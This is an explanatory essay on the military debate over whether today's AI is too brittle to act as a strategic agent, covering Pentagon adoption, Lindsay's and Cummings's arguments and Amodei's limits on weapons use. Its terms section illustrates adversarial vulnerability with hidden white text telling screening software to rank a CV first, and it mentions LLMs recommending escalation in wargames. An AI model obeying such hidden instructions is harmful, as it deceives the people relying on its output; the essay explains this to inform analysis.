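# The military case that current AI is too brittle and unreliable to be a strategic agent

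## What the skeptics claim and what they are answering

Some military officers, defence scholars and safety engineers argue that today's artificial intelligence (AI) is too unreliable to trust with strategy in war. The systems they criticize produce confident but false statements and do badly in conditions their developers did not prepare them for. An enemy can also fool them, and testers cannot predict when these failures will happen. The skeptics conclude that commanders should not hand such systems important decisions now, and some also conclude that AI fit to make those decisions is a long way off. The dispute became practical in December 2025, when the Pentagon began offering commercial AI models to its entire workforce.

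### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use LLMs to answer questions, make plans and operate software. According to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), the breakthrough behind LLMs was the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, and the wider public took notice of LLMs when it released ChatGPT in late 2022.

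Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, though writers differ on how broad its abilities must be. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) defines it more loosely, as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence in "a wide variety" of cognitive tasks.

The phrase "super intelligence" in an official American document from late 2026 is no evidence of a system's ability. On 29 September 2026 President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Simkins reported in *A ‘super’ rebrand* (2026). Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but the Navy's policy applies the new phrase to whatever federal law already defines as AI, according to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* (2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that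 makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans define, which would include a spam filter. In November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, and its existing programmes carried on under the new name, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill noted in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

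A strategic agent is a system that people trust to choose goals and courses of action in a conflict with little human checking. One example would be a system that decided whether to reinforce a front or open talks, and whose orders went out unless somebody stopped them. An LLM that drafts a supply plan for a staff officer to correct is not a strategic agent.

Much of the argument depends on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do in at least some attempts, and reliability, which is how consistently it does it across repeated attempts and changed conditions. A system that gets a task right nine times in ten has the capability, but its chance of succeeding ten times in a row is only about 35%, if the attempts are independent. A programmer who can test each answer can throw the bad ones away, while an officer who has to act on the answer often cannot tell whether it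 is bad. The distinction also matters for the time horizon, a common measure of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon.

The skeptics make four kinds of complaint. The first is hallucination, in which a model produces a fluent, confident output that is false or has no basis in the data supplied. A chatbot asked for books on the history of a village, for example, may invent one with a plausible title and author. The second is adversarial vulnerability, which means that someone can deliberately make a system fail by controlling part of its input or training data. For example, a job applicant can type "rank this CV first" in white letters on a white page, which the recruiter will not see but the screening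 software will read.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. A driver-assistance camera that works well on dry, sunny roads may lose the lane markings under snow. Engineers call a system brittle when its performance falls sharply after a small or unfamiliar change in the input. The snow and the applicant's hidden sentence can both expose brittleness, but only the applicant is trying to. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the Air Force, similarly divides the risks into those from adversaries and those from the operational environment.

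The skeptics' last claim is that AI systems are hard to evaluate. An airline's chatbot may give the right refund rule in a test and still give the wrong one to a customer who words the question differently. The military checks whether a system works, before and after fielding, through a formal process called test and evaluation (T&E). The Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025) concedes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The reasons include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, the opacity of some models and rapid configuration changes, all of which make it hard to generalise from one test to the next situation.

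Human review is the usual remedy for these problems, but it is weakened by automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology raised this concern in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), saying that service members need to recognise when delegating a decision to a machine may be inappropriate, and not defer to it by default.

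### The belief that AGI is close, and the rush to field LLMs

The skeptics are partly answering a belief among some people in defence circles that AGI is near. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, expects it within a decade or sooner. He opens with an imagined future in which OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026 and, by May 2030, American and Chinese systems have destroyed each other and modern technology. He uses "AGI" as a synonym for superintelligence, an artificial intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains, so his date is not directly comparable with forecasts of human-level AI.

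Zweibelson sorts opinion into "boomers, doomers, and groomers". The doomers expect catastrophe, and the groomers think AGI is unstoppable but manageable. The boomers are the skeptics, whom he describes as in denial. He says they expect diminishing returns, a shortage of training data or the uniqueness of human creativity to limit AI, and he answers that AI keeps overcoming such barriers almost as fast as the boomers can propose them. That is a fair reply to someone who says AI will never do a certain thing, but it does not answer a skeptic who grants that AI can do it and asks how often it will get it wrong. Zweibelson partly agrees with the skeptics. He writes that current systems cannot outperform the smartest humans except in "narrow and often fragile tasks", but he expects this to change soon. He does not want a strategic agent either. In the future he imagines, ruin comes within hours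 of the American system taking control of national defence.

The skeptics are also answering a policy. On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military personnel, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial LLMs, beginning with a government version of Google's Gemini. In *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) promised that retrieving relevant documents and checking against Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable" and dramatically reduce the risk of hallucination, but it gave no error rate.

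Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that the platform added two rival models and that Secretary Pete Hegseth told the workforce to use the tools every day and treat AI as a "teammate". BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes early users who liked it for memos, slides and award packages, others who doubted that it could do much more, and officials who worried about hallucinations. Some users first saw it as a pop-up and feared that someone had broken into the network. Use still grew, and by September 2026 a senior official claimed more than two million users in a single week, as Graham reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

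Hegseth set out the wider plan in a strategy memorandum on January 9, 2026, and followed it with a speech on January 12, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) directs the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Of its seven lead projects, Agent Network is closest to the skeptics' worry. It is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps that end in a strike. Decision support still leaves the decision with a person, at least formally, and the memorandum does not mention AGI.

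Hegseth justified the haste by writing that military AI is a race and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not behave quite as intended. He accordingly listed T&E among the "blockers" to clear away. Showing that LLMs make mistakes is therefore not enough to refute him, because he has already accepted some mistakes in exchange for speed. The remaining dispute is over how serious those mistakes would be and whether anyone is in a position to measure that. The Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, found cause for concern on the second point. Military Times reported its finding that the Pentagon office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026.

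Some of the new tools seem to save a lot of work. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The figure comes from the team that made the tool, and it measures time rather than errors. But a skeptic can accept it in full, because the job is narrow and the people who know it best worked with the builders.

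### An older complaint

The complaint predates ChatGPT. In January 2017, JASON, an independent panel of scientists, raised it with the Pentagon in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. The panel found that progress in AI had not systematically dealt with what engineers call the "ilities", among them reliability, maintainability and "attackability". Deep neural networks, which include LLMs, failed in ways for which people had little intuition and even less established engineering practice, and it was unclear whether the usual methods of software validation would work on them at all. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) quoted the panel as calling this a potential roadblock to military use, above all in lethal systems. JASON also advised the Pentagon to invest only modestly in AGI, but its reason was that the field was small and not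 advancing rapidly. It did not argue that AGI was remote because neural networks were fragile. The panel had seen only unclassified basic research, as Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* pointed out, and its assessment of AGI dates from before the first GPT model. The engineering complaint has held up better, and much of it reappears in the Pentagon's own test guidebook eight years later.

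Generative AI revived the doubts in 2023 and 2024. The Space Force paused its use in September 2023. The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. Axios' *AI hits trust hurdles with U.S. military* (2024) reported the pause and the warning along with the views of outside scholars. Amy Zegart of Stanford's Hoover Institution said that generative AI dealt badly with unexpected events, such as Hamas attacking in a way nobody had thought possible. Her colleague Jacquelyn Schneider and the AI researcher Max Lamparth had found LLMs recommending escalation in simulated wargames, and they thought it practically impossible to train an LLM only on vetted, high-quality data. Other experts complained that the models could not show how they had reached an answer. Less than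 two years later, the Pentagon was urging all its employees to use the same kind of tools. The reversal reflects a new willingness to accept risk as well as newer models, so it does not by itself show that the failures have been fixed.

### The argument in four steps

Stated in full, the skeptical argument runs as follows.

1. Current AI systems hallucinate, an adversary can fool them, they fail in unfamiliar conditions, and nobody can test them well enough to know when they will fail.
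2. A strategic agent must not fail in these ways.
3. The failures are inherent in how developers build such systems, or will be slow to cure.
4. AI that could serve as a strategic agent is therefore far off.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay and the engineer Missy Cummings are among the scholars on this side of the debate. Others hold only the first half of the argument, which can stand alone. Steps 1 and 2 support a judgement about deployment readiness, which is whether a system is dependable enough for a given use now. A judgement that a system is not ready can be right today whatever next year's models are like. Similarly, a flying instructor who fails a student on his landings has good reason to keep him from flying solo tomorrow, but she can't tell from the failed test when he will pass. She would also want to know how fast he has been improving and whether the trouble is nerves or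 eyesight.

Step 4 is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level, and only step 3 connects it to the first two steps. The skeptics don't need step 3 to answer a plan to let LLMs run a campaign this year, but they need it to answer Zweibelson, because he already accepts that today's systems are fragile.

Step 3 also joins two claims, that a failure is inherent and that it will be slow to cure, which call for different evidence. To show that a failure is inherent, a skeptic would have to explain, for example, why a model that learns by predicting text must go on fabricating, and why nothing that engineers put around the model, such as a search tool or a second model to check the first, could catch the error in time. To show that it will be slow to cure, a skeptic would need measurements on successive models of how quickly the failure is declining. One claim can be true without the other,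 since an inherent failure might become too rare to matter and a curable one might take engineers decades to fix. Hegseth wrote optimistically that models are becoming "more robust every day", but he offered no figures. Zweibelson cites scores on exams and benchmarks, which measure capability more than reliability.

Step 2 also assumes an acceptable failure rate without stating it. Human strategists misremember, fall for deceptions and prepare for the wrong war, so if "must not fail" means "never", nobody is fit for the job. The sensible comparison is with the officers the system would replace. A skeptic can still ask for more from the machine than from any one officer, because a force that runs copies of a single model may make the same mistake everywhere at once, and an enemy who discovers the mistake can exploit it across the whole force.

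Finally, strategic agents and AGI are different, so a delay to one need not delay the other. If "matching people" at cognitive work includes being as dependable as they are, slow progress on reliability delays AGI by definition. If it only means succeeding in some attempts, AGI could arrive before its makers had good grounds for trusting it with a war, though a government might put it in charge of one anyway.

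## The case that unreliable systems are far from being strategic agents

Scholars make two arguments that the failings of today's AI mean a strategic agent is far off. Jon Lindsay of the Georgia Institute of Technology and several scholars of strategy argue that command depends on judgment, which machines lack. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that war is too uncertain for today's AI to cope with, and that this kind of technology needs years of testing to mature. A model that almost never made mistakes would resolve much of Cummings's objection but very little of Lindsay's.

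### Prediction without judgment

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". By AGI he means a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, which is a higher bar than matching people at nearly all cognitive work. He grants that machines already beat people at chess and Go and will beat them at many other specific tasks. He also sees an important role for AI in national security organisations, though he expects it to make their work more complicated.

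Lindsay's reasoning depends little on error rates. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". An LLM produces words that plausibly follow a prompt, and it will produce equally fluent arguments that superintelligence is inevitable and that AGI is nonsense. Lindsay thinks such a system has nothing to lose and cannot make moral or institutional commitments, unlike people at war, who are resolved to kill and die.

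Lindsay adds that AI firms and defence contractors profit from talk of AGI. That is a good reason to check their forecasts, but it does not show that they are wrong, since the firms would talk the same way if the forecasts were right. He also admits that he cannot do justice to the deeper questions in a short piece. He gives his fuller reasoning in earlier work with the economist Avi Goldfarb.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" in the statistical sense of filling in missing information from what is available, so it includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting where the tank will go. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. In an example from *Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), knowing the likelihood of rain does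 not help you decide whether to take an umbrella until you know how much you like staying dry and how much you dislike carrying one.

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that as machine prediction becomes easier to obtain, good data and clear judgment become more valuable, just as demand for butter rises when bread gets cheaper. They add that both may be scarcer in war than in commerce. They conclude that armies that rely more on AI will depend more on people, and that uncertainty and controversy will continue.

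The 2020 paper sorts military tasks by how plentiful the data are and how easily people can define what they want.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

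Strategy falls in the scheme's least suitable category for machines, but the scheme allows for a good deal of automation elsewhere. If a commander can say in advance what should happen under which conditions, one human judgment can govern thousands of machine decisions. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, but depression and diabetes need a doctor who knows the patient.

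The shortage of data is the more practical half of the argument. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI's commercial success may not carry over to war, because commercial AI depends on abundant data, many opportunities for training and a setting governed by law, while wars are rare, confused and lawless. An online shop can learn from millions of purchases a day, but there is no comparable record of wars over Taiwan. The enemy also has good reason to make past data useless. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 that if AI becomes good at solving a given problem, a savvy adversary will try to change the problem.

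The same article revives a 1980s argument by the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. The shield's software would have had to work the first time it was used in a war, against targets and decoys whose characteristics the enemy could change on the day of the attack. Parnas pointed out that military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Parnas was writing about rules that programmers write by hand, but a system that learns its rules from data would also have to work in its first war without having been tested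 in one.

LLMs have somewhat weakened the data half of the argument since 2020. The table treats data as something an organisation has or lacks for each task, but an LLM trained on a vast amount of general text can attempt tasks for which nobody has collected examples, though it may not do them well. This doesn't affect the judgment half, which never depended on a shortage of data.

### The argument from abduction

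In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), international relations scholars Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen reach a similar conclusion on logical grounds. They say that war demands abduction, or forming the best explanation from sparse evidence. Machine learning instead relies on induction, or generalising from past cases.

Suppose a headquarters notices that an enemy division's radios have gone silent. An analyst reasoning by induction would look up what followed earlier silences, and would need enough of them to see a pattern. An analyst reasoning by abduction would look for a single explanation for the silence, the bridging equipment someone saw yesterday, and the sudden dismissal of the division's general, and the true explanation may be something that has never happened before.

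Hunter and Bowen argue that one form of logic cannot replace the other, so more data or computing power would not make AI very useful in command, whether for tactics or strategy. In a note they add that "general" AI exists only in science fiction and that no known research programme could lead to it, a view they take from Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI*. If they are right, the problem extends to intelligence work, which Goldfarb and Lindsay had counted among the tasks that people and machines could share. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published by the CIA, describes abduction as the most common form of inference in that field.

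Gallitelli (2025), a serving major in the Italian Army, makes a version of this case in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* by retelling an apocryphal story from 1967. Pentagon officials fed their computer everything they could count and asked it when they would win in Vietnam. When they came back after the weekend, its answer was "You won in 1965". Body counts were similarly misleading in the real war, because units inflated the enemy's losses to please their superiors and the totals did not measure the Viet Cong's determination. Gallitelli cites a later study in which only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. He still wants officers to use AI in planning for its speed, but not to depend on it blindly.

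His warning about metrics is convincing, but the general argument from induction has a gap, because how engineers trained a system does not settle what it can do. Anyone can describe the silent radios to an LLM and ask for explanations, and it will offer several, some of which may be good. Hunter and Bowen submitted their paper in November 2022, when few people had tried this. A defender could reply that the model only rearranges explanations people have already written down and so would fail in a truly new situation. That may be so, but it is a prediction about performance, which logic alone cannot settle. Someone could test it by giving models and officers the same new puzzles.

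Gallitelli's own examples also count against humans. He cites the German offensives that began in 1939 and Ukraine's resistance in 2022 as events that past experience could not predict, but the people who failed to predict them were capable of abduction.

### What fewer errors would change

In the autumn of 1950, after United Nations forces had driven the North Koreans back, President Truman had to decide whether those forces should cross the 38th parallel and try to unify Korea. An LLM that never hallucinated and whose forecasts always came true could have predicted that China would intervene and roughly how many soldiers would die. But it could not have determined whether a united Korea was worth that many lives, because that question has no correct answer until somebody decides what matters. That decision has no error rate to improve, so better reliability scores do not answer Lindsay's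 argument.

The example also shows the limits of his argument. Truman did not want a war with China, so he would probably have stopped at the parallel if he had predicted that China would intervene. A fair amount of what people praise as strategic judgment is prediction of this kind, and a machine that predicted better would take over part of the commander's job even if its makers never addressed the question of values.

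Other defence writers have noted that reliability is a poor measure for strategy. *From Reliability to Fit*, from the Army War College's press, points out that the usual grounds for trust, such as good data and a validated model, help least when a system produces plans or assessments of enemy intent. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, accordingly proposes judging the people and machines together, by how well the combined system suits the situation it has to work in. Both works are concerned with how a commander could know whether a machine's plan is better, and neither implies that a machine could not produce the better plan.

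It is less clear whether the argument from judgment is about what AI systems can do or what they are. In one sense, to judge is to rank outcomes and choose between them. An LLM can already produce such a ranking, and engineers can train it towards goals they choose. Its rankings may be foolish, or may change when someone rephrases the question, but tests can measure these defects and later models might reduce them. In another sense, to judge is to care about the result and answer for it, and even a wise ranking could not prove that a machine does that.

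Most of what Lindsay writes about computers that don't give a damn belongs to the second sense, which doesn't by itself limit performance. A chess program can beat people who care about winning even though it does not. To reach "approximately zero", Lindsay must also claim that a system which cares about nothing cannot perform well in war. He hints at this when he says that command decisions are pragmatic and intuitive, and that LLMs cannot commit themselves to an embodied social world. It is plausible that only someone with a life to lose can tell which facts in a crisis deserve attention, but that is a claim about ability, so a machine's performance could count against it.

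The economic version does not supply the missing claim either. Agrawal and his co-authors wrote in *Prediction Machines* that only humans provide judgment, since only humans can express the relative rewards of different actions. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, formalized the same idea in a model where a person has to work out the payoffs. This assumption is sensible for studying firms that buy prediction software, but it is not evidence about what later machines will be able to do. In a Georgia Tech article about *Prediction and Judgment*, Lindsay says that moral decisions in a confusing and frightening situation need human sense-making, but that restates the conclusion without testing it.

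Lindsay gives AGI the same chance of arriving by 2027 as by 2041, because he thinks the idea of AGI rests on a misunderstanding of what people are. Someone who thought AI was merely immature would give the later date a better chance. This suggests that his argument is mainly about what machines are. His forecast would therefore be much the same if present systems were reliable.

The argument is stronger as a reason for keeping people in charge. Citizens may reasonably want the choice between war and peace to belong to somebody they can question and remove, even if a machine would choose equally well. That reason holds at any level of machine ability, so it does not help predict when machines will be able to make the choice. It also will not restrain a government that does not share the concern.

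A machine with nothing at stake can still shape strategy while a person signs the orders. Hill and Blair, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2025, expect advanced AI to suggest plans as baffling to commanders as Grant's plan for Vicksburg was to Sherman. Grant left his supply depots behind, marched between two enemy forces and took the town. Hill and Blair ask how a commander could justifiably trust such a plan when nobody can follow the machine's reasoning. Their forecast comes without test results, but the system it describes would do strategically important work without caring about anything.

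### Reasoning under uncertainty

Cummings makes a more practical argument that is easier to test against evidence. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Cummings divides reasoning into four levels. Each level builds on the one below it and handles more uncertainty.

- **Skill** keeps the basic function going. A drone's autopilot holds it in balanced flight.
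- **Rules** are stored procedures, such as staying inside a set area and taking photographs.
- **Knowledge** takes over when no rule fits. The system has to form a plan from imperfect information and carry it out.
- **Expertise** is for situations with no obvious solution and many unknowns. It requires intuition and the ability to imagine quickly how things might turn out.

In her view, conventional automation and older kinds of machine learning handle skills and rules well, but no drone manages the two levels above those, so people have to supervise remotely. She describes the loss of a US MQ-9 drone in 2023, when a Russian jet flew very close, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and the communication delay kept its operators from intervening.

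Her example of expertise comes from the 1991 Gulf War. The Iraqis put up a sign in English at a plant saying it was a baby milk factory. The Americans bombed the plant and reported that the sign was a ruse and the plant was a biological weapons facility. People still argue about whether it was a legitimate target.

Skill would get an aircraft to the plant, and rules would keep it on its route and perhaps forbid attacks on civilian factories. But applying that last rule requires deciding whether the plant is civilian. A camera that read the sign perfectly wouldn't settle this, because Iraq might have used English either to fool the Americans or to ask them not to bomb a place that made food for babies. Cummings writes that the decider would need to find out whether the plant had ever made milk, weapons or both, whether someone could have converted it, and whether the Iraqis were trying to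 deceive. Much of this would probably be impossible to learn in the time available.

An LLM could also leave the officers worse informed than they would be without it, for example by inventing a record of the plant importing laboratory equipment. Cummings calls such fabrications inherent to generative AI and argues that they add uncertainty to the situations where people hope AI will reduce it.

She does not think human supervision solves this. Operators who receive many false reports under time pressure become overloaded, which makes automation bias more likely. She therefore proposes banning generative AI from controlling, directing, guiding or governing any weapon, and she considers the technology unready even as an assistive tool in weapon systems. The ban would last until developers can reliably predict hallucinations and have realistic places to test their systems.

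She asks for errors to be predictable because she thinks eradicating them is impossible. Engineers can work around a weakness they know about. If they knew, for example, that a self-driving car was more likely to detect nonexistent objects in the shadows of a tunnel, they could brighten its headlights in tunnels. Her standard is more reasonable than it first sounds because it does not require a machine that never errs.

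The baby-milk example only partly supports Cummings's argument. It shows that the decision was hard, but not that human experts got it right, and the continuing debate suggests that they may not have. She describes what reasoning at each of her four levels involves but gives no figures for how often experienced officers succeed at the top level, so there is no human success rate to compare with a machine's. The ban also covers easier cases than this one. Cummings concedes that AI could succeed in an engagement with little uncertainty, such as striking a building on a sunny day. The unpredictability of an LLM's errors would still rule it out there.

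### Evidence from an old model

Cummings relies heavily on studies of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to show that generative AI cannot reason dependably. She reports that GPT-4 made a successful plan in about 12% of attempts without significant human help. In a route-planning test it succeeded 10.3% of the time, and only 14.7% when researchers tried to get it to visualise the grid. On difficult eye-disease cases its average accuracy ranged from 43.1% to 67.6%, far below that of trainee doctors.

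She chose GPT-4 because it was the most recent model with many published studies of its reasoning, not counting preprints (papers posted before peer review). Excluding preprints keeps out weak work, but it also guarantees that the evidence is out of date, because new models appear faster than journals and conferences can publish tests of them.

The 12% planning figure is out of date. It comes from Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, who tested whether models could plan a series of actions in simple puzzle worlds. In September 2024 the same group tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. It solved nearly all the standard block-stacking puzzles, but it was still brittle. Its success rate fell steeply when the researchers disguised the puzzles with unfamiliar words or made the required plans longer. By October 2026 that model is old too, so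 neither result shows how well a current model plans.

Her complaint about spatial reasoning may have held up better. According to Military Strategy Magazine, recent Army War College experiments with staff officers found that LLMs still could not compute reliably or do real geospatial reasoning.

However, even a large improvement would not be enough to lift her ban, because her condition for lifting it depends on predicting failures. A current model that planned correctly 97 times in 100 would still not meet that condition if nobody could tell beforehand which three plans would fail, or how badly. The old scores matter to her separate claim that such reasoning is well outside what generative AI can do.

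### Self-driving cars as a precedent

No public data exist on generative AI in weapons, so Cummings looks at self-driving cars, which she calls arguably the most advanced AI agents visible to the public. Their accidents show how such systems can fail in unusual situations. In March 2023 a car from the company Cruise ran into the back of a bus in San Francisco. Its sensors detected the bus, but the bus was articulated, with a flexible joint in the middle, and the software in effect filtered out the rear half. A truck reversing through a tight turn hit other self-driving cars because they did not back up to make room, although any human driver would have understood what the truck was doing.

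Cummings reports that about 10% of the crashes in the federal data happened because the car missed an object, and roughly twice as many because it detected one that wasn't there. In the second kind, the car brakes hard and the vehicle behind runs into it. These figures are useful for finding faults, but they are shares of the crashes that companies reported, so they don't show whether the cars crash often. For that she would need crashes per mile and a comparable figure for human drivers, and she gives neither.

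She also says that no true self-driving cars exist, because all of them require direct human oversight. Whether this is correct depends on what "direct" means. Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, carries paying passengers with nobody in the driving seat. By the company's account, its remote staff answer questions when a car is unsure what to do, but the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. The service still relies on people, which supports the weaker claim that the cars cannot yet handle everything by themselves. But her word for the remote staff, "babysitters", suggests closer attention than they give, since they are on call and do not watch the road as a driver does.

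The safety record is also better than her examples suggest. In 2025 Waymo's researchers reported far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same areas. These figures deserve some caution because Waymo was reporting on itself, in cities it chose to operate in. But they do compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, and they suggest that a system can make strange mistakes and still do less harm than the people it replaces.

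That success doesn't show that AI would be reliable in war. A robotaxi drives on streets its owner has mapped, among other drivers who nearly all want to avoid a collision. When it is unsure, it can usually stop and call for help. In war, an enemy will deliberately alter the surroundings and jam the communications used to call for help, and a country under attack can't stop and wait. So if Cummings underestimates self-driving cars, her conclusion about weapons may still be right, though the cars support it less than she claims.

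### How long maturing takes

Cummings's claim that dependable autonomous systems take a long time to mature bears on timelines, though she gives no date for AGI or for when generative AI might be safe in weapons. To support the claim, she compares three technologies, counting the years each spent in development before it came into use and the years it has been in use up to 2025.

| Technology | Military development | Military use | Commercial development | Commercial use |
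|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 30 years | 30 years | 8 years | 19 years |
| Self-driving cars | 4 years | None | 6 years | 10 years |
| Generative AI | None | None | 6 years | 5 years |

Drones spent 30 years in military development, from 1965 to the first deployment of the Predator in 1995. Commercial development began in 1998, and regulators allowed commercial drones into American airspace in 2006, 41 years after military development started. Cummings argues that the military's long and expensive testing revealed the drones' weaknesses and led to better designs. Self-driving cars had only a few years of military development and generative AI had none, so in her view both reached the public before anyone understood how they fail.

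The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the waits depend heavily on where each count begins and ends. American reconnaissance drones flew thousands of missions over Vietnam and its neighbours in the 1960s and 1970s, long before the Predator. If those flights count as deployment, most of the 30-year wait disappears. She also dates Waymo's first limited commercial service to 2015, but the company launched its paid taxi service in Phoenix only in December 2018. That correction helps her case, because it makes the wait nine years instead of six.

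The starting point for generative AI is harder to defend. Cummings begins in 2014, with the first paper on generative adversarial networks, an earlier method of producing images. Her six years of development would shrink to three if she counted from the transformer in 2017, and would grow longer than the development of drones if she counted from the first artificial neural networks in the mid-twentieth century. The zero for military use in her last column has been out of date since December 2025, when the military began using GenAI.mil, mostly for office work.

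If the trend in the table continued, the next technology would arrive even faster. Cummings interprets the shrinking times as a sign that developers skipped the testing. She may well be right, but the table cannot show this because it records when people began to use each technology, not how often it failed before or after. Three cases are also few to support a general law about how long such systems take.

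Self-driving cars are the best of the three for her purpose, because their developers had plenty of money, promised cheap robotaxis and then fell behind. They could make a car drive itself long before they could trust it with rare situations, such as the reversing truck. LLMs might face the same delay, but its length would depend on how often a system can practise and how quickly it learns that it was wrong. A program that writes software can run its code and find some of its mistakes within seconds. Cummings says that systems of this kind cannot mature without exposure to the real world, and she asks for test ranges because they should not get that exposure on a battlefield. A range could stage the reversing truck a thousand times, but it could not repeat a decision like Truman's, which came once and took months to prove wrong.

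## The case that unreliability limits use today and not the pace of progress

Someone can believe both that today's AI is too unreliable to control a weapon and that far more capable AI is coming soon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes both. In February 2026 he refused to let the Pentagon use his company's model, Claude, in weapons that pick and attack their own targets, because it was not reliable enough. Anthropic lost its military business as a result, and the refusal started a legal fight that was still going on in November. By September Amodei was warning that AI was advancing so quickly that companies needed to slow down.

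### What Amodei refused

Anthropic had been willing to supply the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. He wanted to keep two uses off limits: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which he described as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely".

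He had different reasons for the two. He called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said that the law had not caught up with what AI can do. That objection would still stand if Claude never made a mistake. He was less absolute about weapons. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and he allowed that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgment of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". Lindsay would probably agree that machines lack judgment, but he would not expect guardrails to make up for it.

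Amodei also offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but he says it did not accept. The offer suggests he thinks the faults can be fixed, though he did not say how long that would take.

Anthropic's exceptions may seem oddly placed to anyone worried about strategic agents, because the company objected to Claude killing without a person involved but accepted Claude helping to plan operations. A model that decided which front to reinforce would not be a fully autonomous weapon if soldiers aimed every gun. Amodei was judging whether Claude was ready for one use, and he did not discuss whether it was fit to replace a general.

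### Why fast progress is consistent with this

In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One of his reasons was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he wrote that this was "starting to happen" across the industry, though not yet fully autonomously.

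These claims do not contradict the February statement, which was about how good the systems are, not how fast they are improving. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 100 engagements and the army will accept once in 10,000. If engineers halve the error rate every year, the weapon will meet that standard in between six and seven years. If they halve it every four months, it will take a little over two. Progress is fast in both cases, so Amodei's two claims could both be true and the date could still be uncertain by years.

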